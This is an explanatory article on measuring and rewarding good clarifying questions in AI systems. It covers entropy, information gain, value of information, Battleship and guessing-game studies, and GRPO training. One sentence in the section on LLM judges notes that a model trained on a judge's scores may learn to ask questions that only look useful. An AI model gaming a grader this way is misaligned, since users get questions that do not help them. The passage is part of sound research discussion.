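# How to Evaluate and Reward AI Systems for Asking Good Questions

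## What makes a question good, and what a score needs

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in conversation. An agent is a language model that can also act, for example by searching the web, editing files or paying for things. Developers mostly test and train these systems on their answers. But many requests leave out something the system needs, and the result then depends on whether it asks and what it asks. Evaluating that skill means measuring how good the system's questions are. Developers can then turn the measurement into a reward, which is a number that training is designed to increase.

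Suppose someone tells an agent, "Book me a flight to London next week." This request is underspecified, meaning that it lacks information the agent needs to do what the user intends. It doesn't give a day, departure airport, budget or return date. The agent can guess, for example by buying a ticket for Tuesday morning. It can decline, which researchers call abstention, for example by replying only that it doesn't know which day the user means. Or it can ask a clarifying question to get the information that was missing or ambiguous.

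When a flight request leaves out a detail, guessing is quickest, but a wrong guess costs a cancellation fee. Declining avoids the fee but leaves the user without a ticket. Asking takes a few seconds of the user's time and helps only if the question is a good one. "Which day?" is more useful than "Could you tell me more about your trip?", and a question about the departure airport is wasted if the user's saved profile already shows it. Over-asking means asking a question when the answer is already available, nobody can supply it, or it would change nothing.

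### Four kinds of question

Whether a question is good depends on its purpose. An identifying question narrows down a hidden fact that exists whether or not anyone asks, such as which illness a patient has. A doctor's question about whether the pain gets worse after meals is good if either answer would rule out many possible illnesses. The usual measure is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that the answer will bring.

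A system asks a clarifying question to find out what a user wants. Sometimes this is close to a hidden fact, such as which airport a traveller has in mind. But people often haven't chosen between a cheap flight and a fast one until somebody offers them the choice, and many of their preferences make no difference to the booking. The more natural measure here is the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to be if the system learns the answer first.

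Study and practice questions help someone learn. A teacher who asks a pupil for the derivative of x² already knows the answer, so the question's value depends on what the pupil can do afterwards rather than on the teacher's uncertainty. Research questions open an inquiry. When a scientist asks one, nobody knows the answer, finding it may take months of experiments, and part of the question's value is the further work it makes possible.

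Two questions with the same wording can be of different kinds. "What is the boiling point of ethanol?" is an identifying question when a chemist who has forgotten the answer asks it, and a practice question when an examiner asks it.

### Why questions are harder to grade than answers

A question such as "Which day do you want to leave?" is neither true nor false, so a grader has no answer key to check it against. *There Is No Such Thing as a Dumb Question* (Shin, Kim and Ryu, 2025), a cognitive science paper, starts from this point and adds that whether a question is fitting depends on its context. An older method compared a machine's question with one a person had written for the same situation and counted the overlap in wording. This works tolerably for translation but fails for questions, because the same situation allows many good questions that may share hardly any words.

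Their alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria with a description for each score from one to five. Three criteria concern whether the question suits the conversation: whether it follows smoothly, whether the other party could answer it, and whether it is respectful. Three more concern whether it serves its purpose: whether it is clear, is coherent with the topic, and seeks useful information. The rubric has blanks for who will answer and what the conversation is meant to achieve. A language model then assigns the scores.

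Shin and colleagues tested it on a transcript in which a caller has moved from a county to a city and wonders whether he must re-register his car. The human agent had asked whether only the address was changing, not the ownership. The researchers wrote two bad alternatives, one about changing the name on the registration and one about whether the caller liked his new home. When the stated goal was information, both scored below the real question. When the goal was friendly small talk, the question about the new home scored well and the one about the name still scored low. This shows that the same question can be good or bad depending on its purpose. But the test used only three questions, two of them written to fail, so it gives little evidence about the finer differences that would separate one competent model from another.

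The worth of a question also depends on what the asker already knows, which a grader can't see from the question alone. A transcript shows only what happened, so if an agent asks which day the user wants to fly and then books the right flight, the grader can't tell whether a guess would have done as well. To find out, a researcher has to run the same request with and without the question, or fix the hidden facts beforehand and calculate how well a guess would do.

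### The parts of a test

A test of asking therefore needs an asker, some hidden information, an answerer who has that information, a limit or penalty on asking, and a final result that depends on what the asker found out. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) builds all five into a version of the board game Battleship. The asker, or Captain, sees a partly revealed eight-by-eight grid and on each turn either asks a question or fires at a tile. The hidden information is the positions of the ships. The answerer, or Spotter, sees the whole board and may reply only yes or no. Questions and shots are both limited. The final result is a targeting score that combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship tiles found.

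The researchers had 42 people play 126 games in pairs. Pairs who asked more questions tended to score higher (correlation 0.684), but it is unclear whether the questions improved their shooting or better players simply asked more.

A mistake in any of these parts can spoil the score. In earlier versions of the Battleship task, a player could in principle ask for the coordinates of all the ships, so Grand and colleagues restricted the replies to yes and no. Similarly, a test traveller who answers "Any details?" with a full itinerary lets a careless asker do as well as a careful one. If the score doesn't penalize questions, the best policy is to ask about everything. To detect over-asking, a test must include some requests that are complete as they stand, because a system that always asks looks perfect when every request is underspecified. Some tests also report the questions' precision (the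 share that were useful) and recall (the share of the needed information that they obtained).

Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the others have twenty yes-or-no questions to identify it, was a parlour game in the nineteenth century. From 2017, psychologists used Battleship boards frozen mid-game to study what people choose to ask. Search engine researchers took up clarifying questions at about the same time. Qulac, a 2019 dataset, collected questions and replies about ambiguous search topics from paid participants. ClariQ turned the idea into an open competition in 2020, with a rating of how badly each query needed clarification. AmbigQA, also from 2020, required a system to list the possible readings of ambiguous factual questions and answer each one, without asking anything itself. In Qulac and ClariQ, people had written the replies in advance, and a system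 mostly chose among questions that already had answers. Many current tests use a language model to answer, so the system can word its own questions and keep asking throughout a game or task.

### From a score to training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An outcome reward comes once, for the final answer or the completed task. If a dialogue contains six questions and ends in a correct booking, an outcome reward credits all six equally, including any that were useless. A per-question reward scores a single question, so the designer needs a way to work out what that question contributed.

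One common procedure is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It relies on the fact that a language model's replies involve chance, so that the same request can produce different attempts. The procedure samples a group of attempts at one request, scores each, and compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

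Training then makes the words in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the words in attempts with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how much the model can change in one step.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the London request, with a reward of 1 for the right flight, 0 for anything else, and a penalty of 0.1 for asking. One attempt guesses correctly (1), one guesses wrongly (0), one declines (0), and one asks for the missing details and then books the right flight (0.9). The average is 0.475 and the standard deviation is about 0.476, so the advantages, in that order, are 1.10, −1.00, −1.00 and 0.89. The lucky guess gets more credit than the question in this group, but the balance can shift over many groups. If asking always leads to the right flight, its reward is always 0.9, while the average reward for guessing equals its success rate, so asking does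 better on average whenever guesses succeed less than 90% of the time. If a model never asks, however, none of its sampled attempts contains a question for the procedure to reinforce, no matter how high the reward for asking would have been.

Training of this sort can take many thousands of dialogues, far more than people could comfortably answer. Researchers therefore use a simulated user, a program, usually a language model, that holds the hidden information and replies to the system under test. It may reveal more than a real person would, be more patient, or give wrong answers. In the Battleship study, Grand and colleagues tested 15 language models as the Spotter, who answers the questions. Accuracy ranged from 52.5%, close to chance, to 92.8%, compared with 92.5% for people. The models did much worse on questions that relied on the earlier conversation, such as "Is it longer than 3 tiles?",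 where "it" is a ship mentioned earlier. Having the models reason step by step and write a short program to work out the reply raised accuracy by 14.7 percentage points on average. A weak answerer can give a false reply to a good question, which lowers the asker's score.

When there is no booking or board to check, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, like the scorer in the car-registration example. A judge is cheap to run and can grade open-ended material. But it grades how useful a question looks, so a model trained on its scores may learn to ask questions that look useful, whether or not the replies help anyone.

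### When developers want their models to ask

The penalty of 0.1 in the flight example was arbitrary, and somebody has to decide how much a user's time is worth. Two leading developers have published relevant documents. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 description of how its model Claude should behave, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". They count asking more clarifying questions than a simple agentic task requires as needlessly unhelpful. They also want Claude to raise concerns before it starts a task, because abandoning work halfway can do more harm than finishing it or never beginning. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses the document directly in training, including to rank responses.

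OpenAI's guidance is more detailed. The company released its first Model Spec, a public account of how it intends its models to behave, in May 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* already listed asking clarifying questions "when necessary" among the defaults. The October 27 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says a model should weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. The model should first look for the missing information in the conversation, in files or on the web, and ask the user only if it is still unsure. Unless a mistake would be serious or the task is too unclear, it should usually make an attempt and mention what further information would help.

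The worked examples show when OpenAI thinks a model should ask. A user who wants a Valentine's card for her husband should get questions about tone and memories, since a generic card would hardly help. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to cover another Rochester. Stopping to ask which city he means breaks the rule. When a user wants the roster of "the Giants", a name that several teams share, the model should ask which team, unless its memory of the user already points to one. In a case close to the London flight, the user gives dates, a departure airport and a part of the city. The model replies with a single message that states its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks for approval before it pays for anything.

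OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since that edition, in December 2025 and August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the rule on asking in either revision, though both entries refer to small edits without listing them. OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a target for its models' behaviour. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well models follow it.

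Both companies treat over-asking as a fault, but neither puts a figure on the downside of asking a question, so anyone who builds a test or a reward has to choose one. The Model Spec's rule on expressing uncertainty ranks outcomes but leaves out asking the user a question. From best to worst, the outcomes are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

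## Information gain: how much an answer is expected to reveal

Expected information gain measures how much uncertainty the answer to a question is expected to remove. It is the usual measure for questions about a hidden fact. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it in 1956 to compare scientific experiments before running them. It suits questions just as well, since a question is like an experiment whose result is the answer.

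### Entropy and expected gain

Lindley's measure builds on entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to measure uncertainty. If a hidden fact has several possible values, each with some probability p, then

entropy = the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the possible values

The result is in bits, or in nats if the logarithm is natural (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose someone has picked one of eight kitchen objects at random. Each object has a probability of 1/8, so the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. It falls to 2 bits when four objects remain and to zero when only one does.

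To find the expected gain of a question, take each possible answer, work out the entropy that would remain after it, and average these figures according to how likely each answer is. Then

expected information gain = entropy before the question − average entropy after the answer

If four of the eight objects are metal, "Is it metal?" leaves four objects whatever the answer, so the gain is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. "Is it the whisk?" removes all 3 bits if the answer is yes, but that happens only one time in eight. Otherwise seven objects remain, with an entropy of 2.81 bits, so a "no" removes only 0.19 bits. The average, about 0.54 bits, is the expected gain, which the asker can compute in advance. The 3 bits and the 0.19 bits are realised gains, which depend on the answer.

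The same number comes out if the calculation starts from the answer instead of the object:

expected information gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer for someone who knows the hidden fact

This quantity is called the mutual information between the hidden fact and the answer. If the answerer is always right, someone who knows the object also knows the answer, so the last term is zero and the gain is the entropy of the answer. *Towards a theory of heuristic and optimal planning for sequential information search* (Nelson, Meder and Jones, 2018) points out that an asker can then find the most informative question without logarithms, by looking for the one whose answer is hardest to predict. For yes/no questions about equally likely objects, that is the question that splits them most evenly. A yes/no question has an expected gain of at most 1 bit, but a question with more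 possible answers can have a higher one.

If the answerer gives the wrong reply 10% of the time, even someone who knows the object can't fully predict the reply. This remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, which lowers the gain from "Is it metal?" from 1 bit to 0.53. For the whisk question, the chance of hearing "yes" becomes 20%, more than a third of those yeses are mistakes, and the gain drops to 0.25 bits. If the answerer were wrong half the time, yes/no questions would provide no information.

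| How the question splits eight objects | Gain if the answerer is always right (bits) | Gain if the answerer is wrong 10% of the time (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 1 and 7 | 0.54 | 0.25 |

All these figures assume that the eight objects are equally likely. If the whisk has a probability of one half and the other seven objects share the rest equally, then, with a reliable answerer, "Is it the whisk?" gains 1 bit, while "Is it metal?", which covers the whisk and three other objects, gains only 0.86 bits. The figures also assume that the list is complete. If the hidden object is not on the list, a series of questions can reduce the entropy to zero and leave the asker certain of the wrong object.

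If an asker computes the gain from its own beliefs, errors in those beliefs carry over to the result. A model that assigns a 99% probability to its user wanting to fly on Tuesday will compute a gain of only 0.08 bits for checking. If users who make such requests want Tuesday only half the time, the expected gain is actually 1 bit. Anyone who uses the measure therefore has to decide where the possibilities and their probabilities come from.

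### What people ask

In Battleship, the rules determine which arrangements of ships are possible. In *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018) used a version with three ships on a six-by-six grid, which allows about 1.6 million arrangements. They showed 40 people 18 partly revealed boards and asked for one question about each. People could ask any question answerable with a single word, number or coordinate. 605 questions remained after the researchers removed those that broke the rules, were ambiguous or were too hard to compute.

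The researchers scored the questions by rewriting each one as a small program, an approach they set out in *Question Asking as Program Generation* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2017). "How long is the blue ship?" becomes a program that counts the blue tiles on any board. Running it on every arrangement still possible shows how likely each answer is, and the formula for expected information gain uses those probabilities to calculate the score. Two questions with the same meaning get the same score even if their wording differs.

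People rarely asked for information the board already revealed, doing so in only 19 of the 605 questions. Questions about a ship's size, direction or neighbours gained 1.26 bits on average, compared with 0.75 for questions about a single tile. The average gain fell when the researchers shuffled the questions among the boards, so people had been fitting their questions to the board in front of them.

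But they seldom found the best question. On one board, asking for the position of the red ship's top left tile would gain 4.09 bits, while asking for its length would gain only 1.45. Yet questions about the length of a particular ship were the most common kind overall, making up 185 of the 605. Across the boards, the correlation between a question's gain and how often people asked it averaged just 0.16. People appear to be much better at recognising an informative question than at thinking of one. When 45 other people ranked six ready-made questions for each board from best to worst, the correlation between their rankings and the computed gain averaged 0.89.

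Part of the reason may be that the most informative questions are often awkward. For example, someone could ask for the length of the red ship, plus ten times the length of the blue one, plus a hundred times the length of the purple one, and learn all three lengths from a single number. Rothe and colleagues (2017) built a statistical model to predict which questions people would ask, using each question's expected gain, complexity and answer type. Leaving out complexity made the predictions much worse. Leaving out expected gain made them only slightly worse on one measure of fit and no worse on another. The evidence that people prefer simple questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that they look for informative ones.

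### Choosing among candidates in Battleship

If thinking of good questions is harder than recognising them, one remedy is to produce several candidates and have a computer pick the most informative. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024), an earlier paper by the same team as the two-player Battleship study, tried a version of this. A language model proposed questions about single boards, and programs scored them. The two-player study extended the approach to whole games of up to 15 questions and 40 shots.

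Grand and colleagues keep a sample of complete boards that fit the tiles revealed so far. A language model translates each question into a short Python program, which runs on every sampled board. The share of boards for which the program returns "yes", weighted by each board's probability, gives the chance of a yes, which determines the expected gain. After each reply, boards that agree with it gain weight. The others lose weight but stay in the sample, because the Spotter, which answers the questions, may be wrong. The researchers used GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, as the Spotter and assumed that 10% of its answers were wrong, so the expected gain from any question was at most 0.53 bits, as in the kitchen example.

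Three models played as Captain, the player who asks and shoots: GPT-5, the older GPT-4o, and Llama-4-Scout, a small model from Meta. Each model played 54 games per method, but the researchers did not test the full combination of methods on GPT-5 because of the cost. When the models chose their own questions, 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's and 14.6% of GPT-4o's had an expected gain of zero, meaning that the board and the earlier replies already settled the answer. GPT-5 and the human players rarely asked such questions. *Sources of Developmental Change in the Efficiency of Information Search* (Ruggeri, Lombrozo and colleagues, 2016) found that children were more likely than adults to keep asking questions after only one possibility remained.

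The researchers then had each model propose up to ten questions and used the one with the highest computed gain. The share of useless questions fell to 0.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 1.2% for GPT-4o. Depending on the model, the average gain per question rose by up to 0.227 bits and reached up to 94% of the maximum.

Better questions alone hardly improved the play of the two weaker models. Their targeting scores, which run from 0 to 1, rose by less than 0.03, probably because the models couldn't work out from the replies where to shoot. The scores rose sharply only when the sampled boards were also used to decide where to shoot and whether to ask or shoot. Llama-4-Scout then went from 0.367 to 0.764 and GPT-4o from 0.450 to 0.782, both ahead of GPT-5, which scored 0.716 unaided. In comparisons on the same boards, Llama-4-Scout's win rate against the human players rose from 8% to 82%, at about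 1% of the cost of running GPT-5. GPT-5 gained little from computed questions and shots.

The rule for when to ask also spread the models' questions out over the game. Under the rule, a model asks only if the answer should improve its next shot enough to justify waiting. Without the rule, the weaker models used almost all of their 15 questions, and Llama-4-Scout tended to ask them at the start. People and GPT-5 asked about eight and saved some for later.

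A test on the board game Guess Who?, where players identify a character by asking about features such as hats and beards, gave similar results. With computed questions and guesses, Llama-4-Scout's success rate rose from 30% to 72% and GPT-4o's from 62% to 90%. Both games suit the method unusually well because a short program can generate every possibility. No such program exists for what a traveller might want from a trip, and Grand and colleagues suggest that in most settings a system would have to learn one.

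### Open-ended questions without a list

In *GuessingGame*, Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) tried to measure information gain without a list of possibilities or a restriction to yes-or-no answers. A language model has up to 50 turns to identify an everyday object and can word its questions freely. A second model knows the object and answers, and a third blocks questions such as "What is the object?". The researchers ran 858 games in each setting, one for each object, and scored the questions in two ways.

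The belief measure relies on yet another model, the interpreter, which reads each question and answer and lists the properties they suggest, with a score for each between −1 and 1. If the answer is "It's shiny and metallic", the interpreter might give metal 0.9, steel 0.7 and aluminium 0.6. The computer multiplies the weight of each property by e raised to its score, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. The gain is the distance between the old and new weights:

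gain = the sum of new weight × log(new weight ÷ old weight) over all the properties

If the weights were true probabilities over a fixed list of rival possibilities, this figure would average out to the expected information gain.

The filter measure uses ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts such as "knives are sharp". It starts with all the objects in the database and keeps those linked to at least one concept close in meaning to the answer. The gain is log₂(number of objects before the answer / number after it), so an answer that halves the list gains 1 bit.

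Both measures predicted how quickly the guesser would succeed. The expected length of a game was 43% shorter when the gain was one standard deviation higher on the belief measure, and 19% shorter when it was one standard deviation higher on the filter measure.

Neither measure is quite the quantity that Lindley defined. Both use the answer that came back, so a lucky guess can score well. The weights in the belief measure also aren't probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities, since an object can be both metal and a kitchen tool. When a property first comes up, the formula sets its old weight to one in a trillion, so it adds far more to the score than a familiar property does. A question can therefore score well for raising a new subject, even if that subject does little to separate the remaining objects. The filter measure depends on what ConceptNet contains. If a fact is missing,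 the filter can remove the right object and still record a gain. Hutson and colleagues warn about gaps in the database and errors by the interpreter, and they call their evidence for the belief measure preliminary.

The scores did help them find a weakness in Llama 3.3, a model from Meta. When it could ask anything, only 5.9% of its questions were open-ended, and it succeeded in 39.4% of games. It often made near-identical guesses instead, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, in New York or in Germany, and the average gain fell sharply when it repeated a type of question. Forbidding two questions of the same type in a row raised its success rate to 80.0%. Requiring open-ended questions, except for final guesses, raised it to 97.4% and cut the average number of questions in successful games from 23.3 to 8.3. The same requirement raised GPT-4o's success rate from 64.1% to 98.5%.

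Some of this improvement comes from the answerer. An open-ended question such as "What is it used for?" may draw a reply that reveals much more than the asker thought to look for, whereas a series of yes/no questions succeeds only if the asker chooses them well. A test that allows open-ended questions therefore measures the asking and answering models together.

Hutson and colleagues also tested four human players. Two of the researchers found the object in 96.3% of their games, and two volunteers new to the task found it in 88.8%. The belief measure tracked the length of these games even more closely than it did for the models, with correlations of −0.95 and −0.90. Four players are too few to say much about people in general.

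### Whether reasoning improves the questions

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026) tested whether this helps by having models try to identify one of the world's 40 most populous cities with up to 30 yes/no questions. A second model answered, and a third crossed off the cities that each answer ruled out. In some games the asker could see the remaining cities, and in others only the conversation. Each model played 120 games in each setting. The information gain from each answer was the drop in entropy, which started at 5.32 bits for 40 equally likely cities.

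| Asker | Can see the remaining cities | Reasons first | Games won | Gain per turn (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | No | 8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | Yes | 94% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | No | 77% | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | Yes | 100% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-30B | No | No | 10% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B | No | Yes | 93% | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | No | 100% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | Yes | 100% | 0.78 |
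| Llama-3.1-8B | No | No | 81% | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | No | 100% | 0.64 |

Reasoning greatly improved the two Qwen models' results when they couldn't see the list. But Llama-3.1-8B won 81% of these games without reasoning, so reasoning isn't necessary for playing reasonably well. The effect of reasoning is also harder to isolate for Qwen3-30B than for Qwen3-8B, because the Qwen3-30B comparison uses two separately trained versions of the model.

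Without the list or reasoning, Qwen3-8B's questions removed an average of 4.95 of the 5.32 bits, nearly enough to leave one city, yet the model won only 8% of its games. If the third model crossed off cities correctly, the conversation contained almost all the information needed, and Qwen3-8B failed to combine it. This resembles the Battleship result, where the weaker models asked better questions but still aimed badly. In both studies a separate program or model keeps track of the possibilities, so the gain measures what an ideal listener could have learned from the answers, which can be much more than the asker learned.

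The gain per turn also adds less evidence than the table suggests. If the list is narrowed to one city, the answers have removed 5.32 bits in total, however many turns that took. A higher gain per turn in such games therefore mostly reflects a shorter game. The measure is more useful for comparing individual questions, or for unfinished games.

Pedrozo and colleagues made such a comparison by extracting the questions that the Qwen models considered in their reasoning and scoring each one. Without the list, the larger model considered about eight questions per turn and picked the highest-scoring one only 25% of the time. The smaller model considered about ten and picked the highest-scoring one 19% of the time. However, the scores are realised gains, not expected ones. When the models could see the list, the larger model's best candidate averaged 1.40 bits, while the expected gain of a yes/no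 question cannot exceed 1 bit. "Is it Tokyo?" would count as the best choice whenever the city was Tokyo, although nobody could have known that beforehand. Some of the apparent mistakes are therefore sensible questions that scored lower than a lucky guess. Such luck averages out over many games, so it is less of a problem for the researchers' proposal to use the gain as a training reward.

### When the best next question starts a worse sequence

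An asker who always chooses the question with the highest expected gain looks only one step ahead. Nelson and colleagues show how this can go wrong with eight equally likely characters and a fixed list of features to ask about. One feature splits the characters four and four, for a gain of 1 bit. After that, no feature splits either group of four in half, so the asker has to separate one character from the other three. The four characters in a group then take one, two, three and three further questions to identify. Including the opening question, the average is 3.25 questions.

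Another feature splits the eight characters into groups of three and five, which gains only 0.95 bits. But a further feature splits the group of five into two and three, and the average game takes 3.125 questions. Starting with the less informative question makes the game shorter because it leaves better questions for later.

The loss in this example is only 4%, but it could be larger in the worst case. Computer scientists have proved that, for games of this kind, choosing questions one step at a time needs at most ln n + 1 times as many questions on average as the best plan, where n is the number of possibilities. For eight possibilities, that is at most about three times as many. Finding the best plan is usually impractical because the number of possible plans grows extremely fast with the number of available questions.

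The problem disappears if the asker can ask about any group of objects, for example "Is it the whisk, the ladle, the mug or the tray?". It can then split the remaining objects as evenly as possible with every question, and no other plan does better when the objects are all equally likely. A chatbot talking to a person has much of this freedom, although people may not enjoy answering such questions. A doctor can only choose among the available medical tests.

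### Uncertainty that makes no difference

Information gain treats every bit as equally valuable. Suppose a player can ask one question about the eight kitchen objects and then gets one guess. Without a question, the guess is right one time in eight. After "Is it metal?", four objects remain, so the chance is one in four. After "Is it the whisk?", the player is certain one time in eight and otherwise guesses among seven objects, which also gives an overall chance of one in four. The first question gains 1 bit and the second 0.54, but both double the player's chance of guessing correctly. Nelson and colleagues prove that this holds for any yes/no question in such a game, as long as its answer isn't already known.

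In Battleship, the answer to "How many tiles do the ships cover?" can rule out many arrangements without helping a player decide where the ships are. When Rothe and colleagues asked people to rank questions, they compared the rankings with both information gain and a form of the value of information. In their version of the game, players finish by colouring in the hidden tiles, and this second score was the number of colouring mistakes that the answer should prevent. It predicted people's choices better than information gain did for 36 of the 45 people. In a further experiment, people received the answer to their favourite question, coloured in the board and earned money for each correct tile. The second score was again the better predictor for 30 of 41 people.

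## Value of information: whether an answer would change a decision

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School set out the theory of the value of information in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and the engineer Ronald Howard developed it in a 1966 paper, "Information Value Theory". It requires a payoff for every outcome, meaning a number for how good the outcome is, in points, money or any other unit. Then

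value of information = expected payoff of acting after the answer − expected payoff of acting now

net value = value of information − cost of asking

An agent that follows this rule asks the question with the highest net value. If no question has a net value above zero, it acts at once.

### A flight on Friday or Saturday

Suppose an agent estimates a 70% chance that its user wants to fly on Friday and a 30% chance that she wants Saturday. Booking the right day earns 100 points, and booking the wrong day loses 50. Booking Friday without asking earns 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55 points on average, while booking Saturday would average −5. If the agent asks which day she wants, it always books the right one and earns 100. The question is therefore worth 100 − 55 = 45 points, before subtracting any penalty for asking. All of this value comes from the 30% of cases where the answer changes the booking,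 replacing a loss of 50 with a gain of 100, so it can also be calculated as 0.3 × 150 = 45.

This question carries 0.88 bits by the measure in the previous section. Suppose the agent also doesn't know which of two equally likely hotel wings the user is staying in. A question about the wing carries 1 bit, but the question is worth nothing if the booking doesn't depend on the answer. An agent that maximised information gain would still ask it first.

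The value also changes with the stakes, while the number of bits stays the same. If the airline lets the user switch days for 5 points, a wrong booking is still worth 95, so the question about the day is worth only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points. If asking takes 3 points off the score, the agent should now book Friday without asking.

Many systems use a simpler rule and ask whenever their confidence in the best guess is below some threshold, but a threshold that works for one task can be badly wrong for another. With the original payoffs and a 3-point penalty for asking, the right threshold is 98%. With the small penalty for switching, the agent shouldn't ask even if the two days are equally likely.

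### Perfect and partial answers

A reliable answer about the day removes the agent's uncertainty about it. Decision theorists call the expected gain from such an answer, here 45 points, the expected value of perfect information. No question about the day can be worth more than this, so if asking would lose the agent more than 45 points, it can skip questions about the day.

Most answers give only partial information. If the user names the wrong day 10% of the time, an agent that follows her reply averages 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85 points, and the question is worth 30. If she is wrong 30% of the time, following her reply averages 55, the same as booking Friday without asking, so the question is worth nothing even though her reply still carries 0.10 bits of information.

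Asking a free question can't lower an agent's expected payoff if its probabilities are right, because the agent can ignore the answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result, which they trace to Howard, in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They also show that expected information gain is a special case of the value of information. A question's value equals its expected information gain when the agent's only task is to state a probability for each possibility and its payoff is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Information gain is therefore the right measure when the agent's only aim is to know the fact.

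For other tasks, the ranking of two questions can depend on the decision. David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one source of information is at least as valuable as another for every decision only if the second is equivalent to a garbled copy of the first. Neither the answer about the day nor the answer about the hotel wing is a garbled copy of the other, and someone delivering flowers to the hotel would rather ask about the wing.

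### Ranking questions on a help forum

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, applied value of information to clarifying questions on StackExchange, a group of help websites where people often reply to a post by asking for a missing detail. In their example, someone needs help with a setting in the Ubuntu operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. Asking the make of their wifi card is less useful because the answer is unlikely to matter, and asking whether they run one exact version on one exact type of processor will probably get a "no", which hardly helps.

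Their score for a question averages over the answers it might receive:

score = the sum of probability of the answer × usefulness of the post with that answer added

Rao and Daumé call this the expected value of perfect information, but their formula doesn't subtract the value of acting now or the cost of asking. If all the questions have the same cost, leaving these terms out doesn't change how the questions for a given post are ranked. But it does mean the score can't be used to decide whether to ask at all.

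The usefulness in this formula is a learned score rather than the payoff of a decision. Rao and Daumé collected about 77,000 posts, each with a question somebody had asked and the answer. For each post, a search program retrieved ten candidate questions, always including the original. They then trained a neural network to give a high usefulness score to the original question and answer and a low one to the other nine question-answer pairs. The network therefore learned what people tend to ask, which may differ from what would solve the problem.

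Ten technical experts judged the candidate questions for 500 posts, two to a post. They rarely agreed on the single best question (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but one expert's favourite was usually acceptable to the other. The model's first choice was a favourite of at least one expert 27.7% of the time, compared with 25.2% for an ordinary neural network with the same inputs and 17.5% for a random choice. When the researchers removed the original question from the candidates, the differences between the neural networks were no longer statistically significant. The study is therefore weak evidence that calculating expected value improves the choice of question.

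### Deciding whether to ask

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model estimate the full net value of a question, including the burden of asking it, without extra training. The model first assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, then proposes a few yes/no or multiple-choice questions. For each question, it predicts the user's possible replies and re-estimates its probabilities as if it had received each one. The results give the expected payoff of acting after the answer, which the agent uses to decide whether to ask.

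They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025, in four domains:

- **Animal guessing:** the model identifies one of 100 animals, and a correct guess pays 1.
- **Medical diagnosis:** the model chooses among 15 conditions, using records of real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct diagnosis pays 10.
- **Flight recommendation:** the model sees five of a user's earlier choices and predicts which of three new flights the user will prefer.
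- **Online shopping:** the researchers removed details such as size and colour from the requests, and another model scored each purchase from 0 to 1 against the product the user wanted.

Dong and colleagues represent the user's effort as a fixed penalty per question, usually 0.01 or 0.05, in the same units as the payoff. They compare their agent with agents that ask a fixed number of questions and agents that keep asking until their stated confidence passes a threshold.

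Two of their examples show how the stakes affect the decision to stop. In one diagnosis, the model was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, and an agent with a 90% threshold would have stopped there with the wrong answer. With a payoff of 10, the model estimated the value of continuing at 0.70, above the cost of 0.05, so it kept asking and reached the right diagnosis, constipation, after the thirteenth question. In an animal game with the same cost, it stopped after eight questions at only 55% confidence and correctly guessed an alpaca. The threshold agent needed 17 questions to make the same guess.

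The overall results are more mixed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Dong and colleagues varied the price of a question in the animal and medical games and compared the net payoff with that of the best alternative, which they found by trying many settings:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative | What the best alternative did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
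| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Asked five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Asked nothing |

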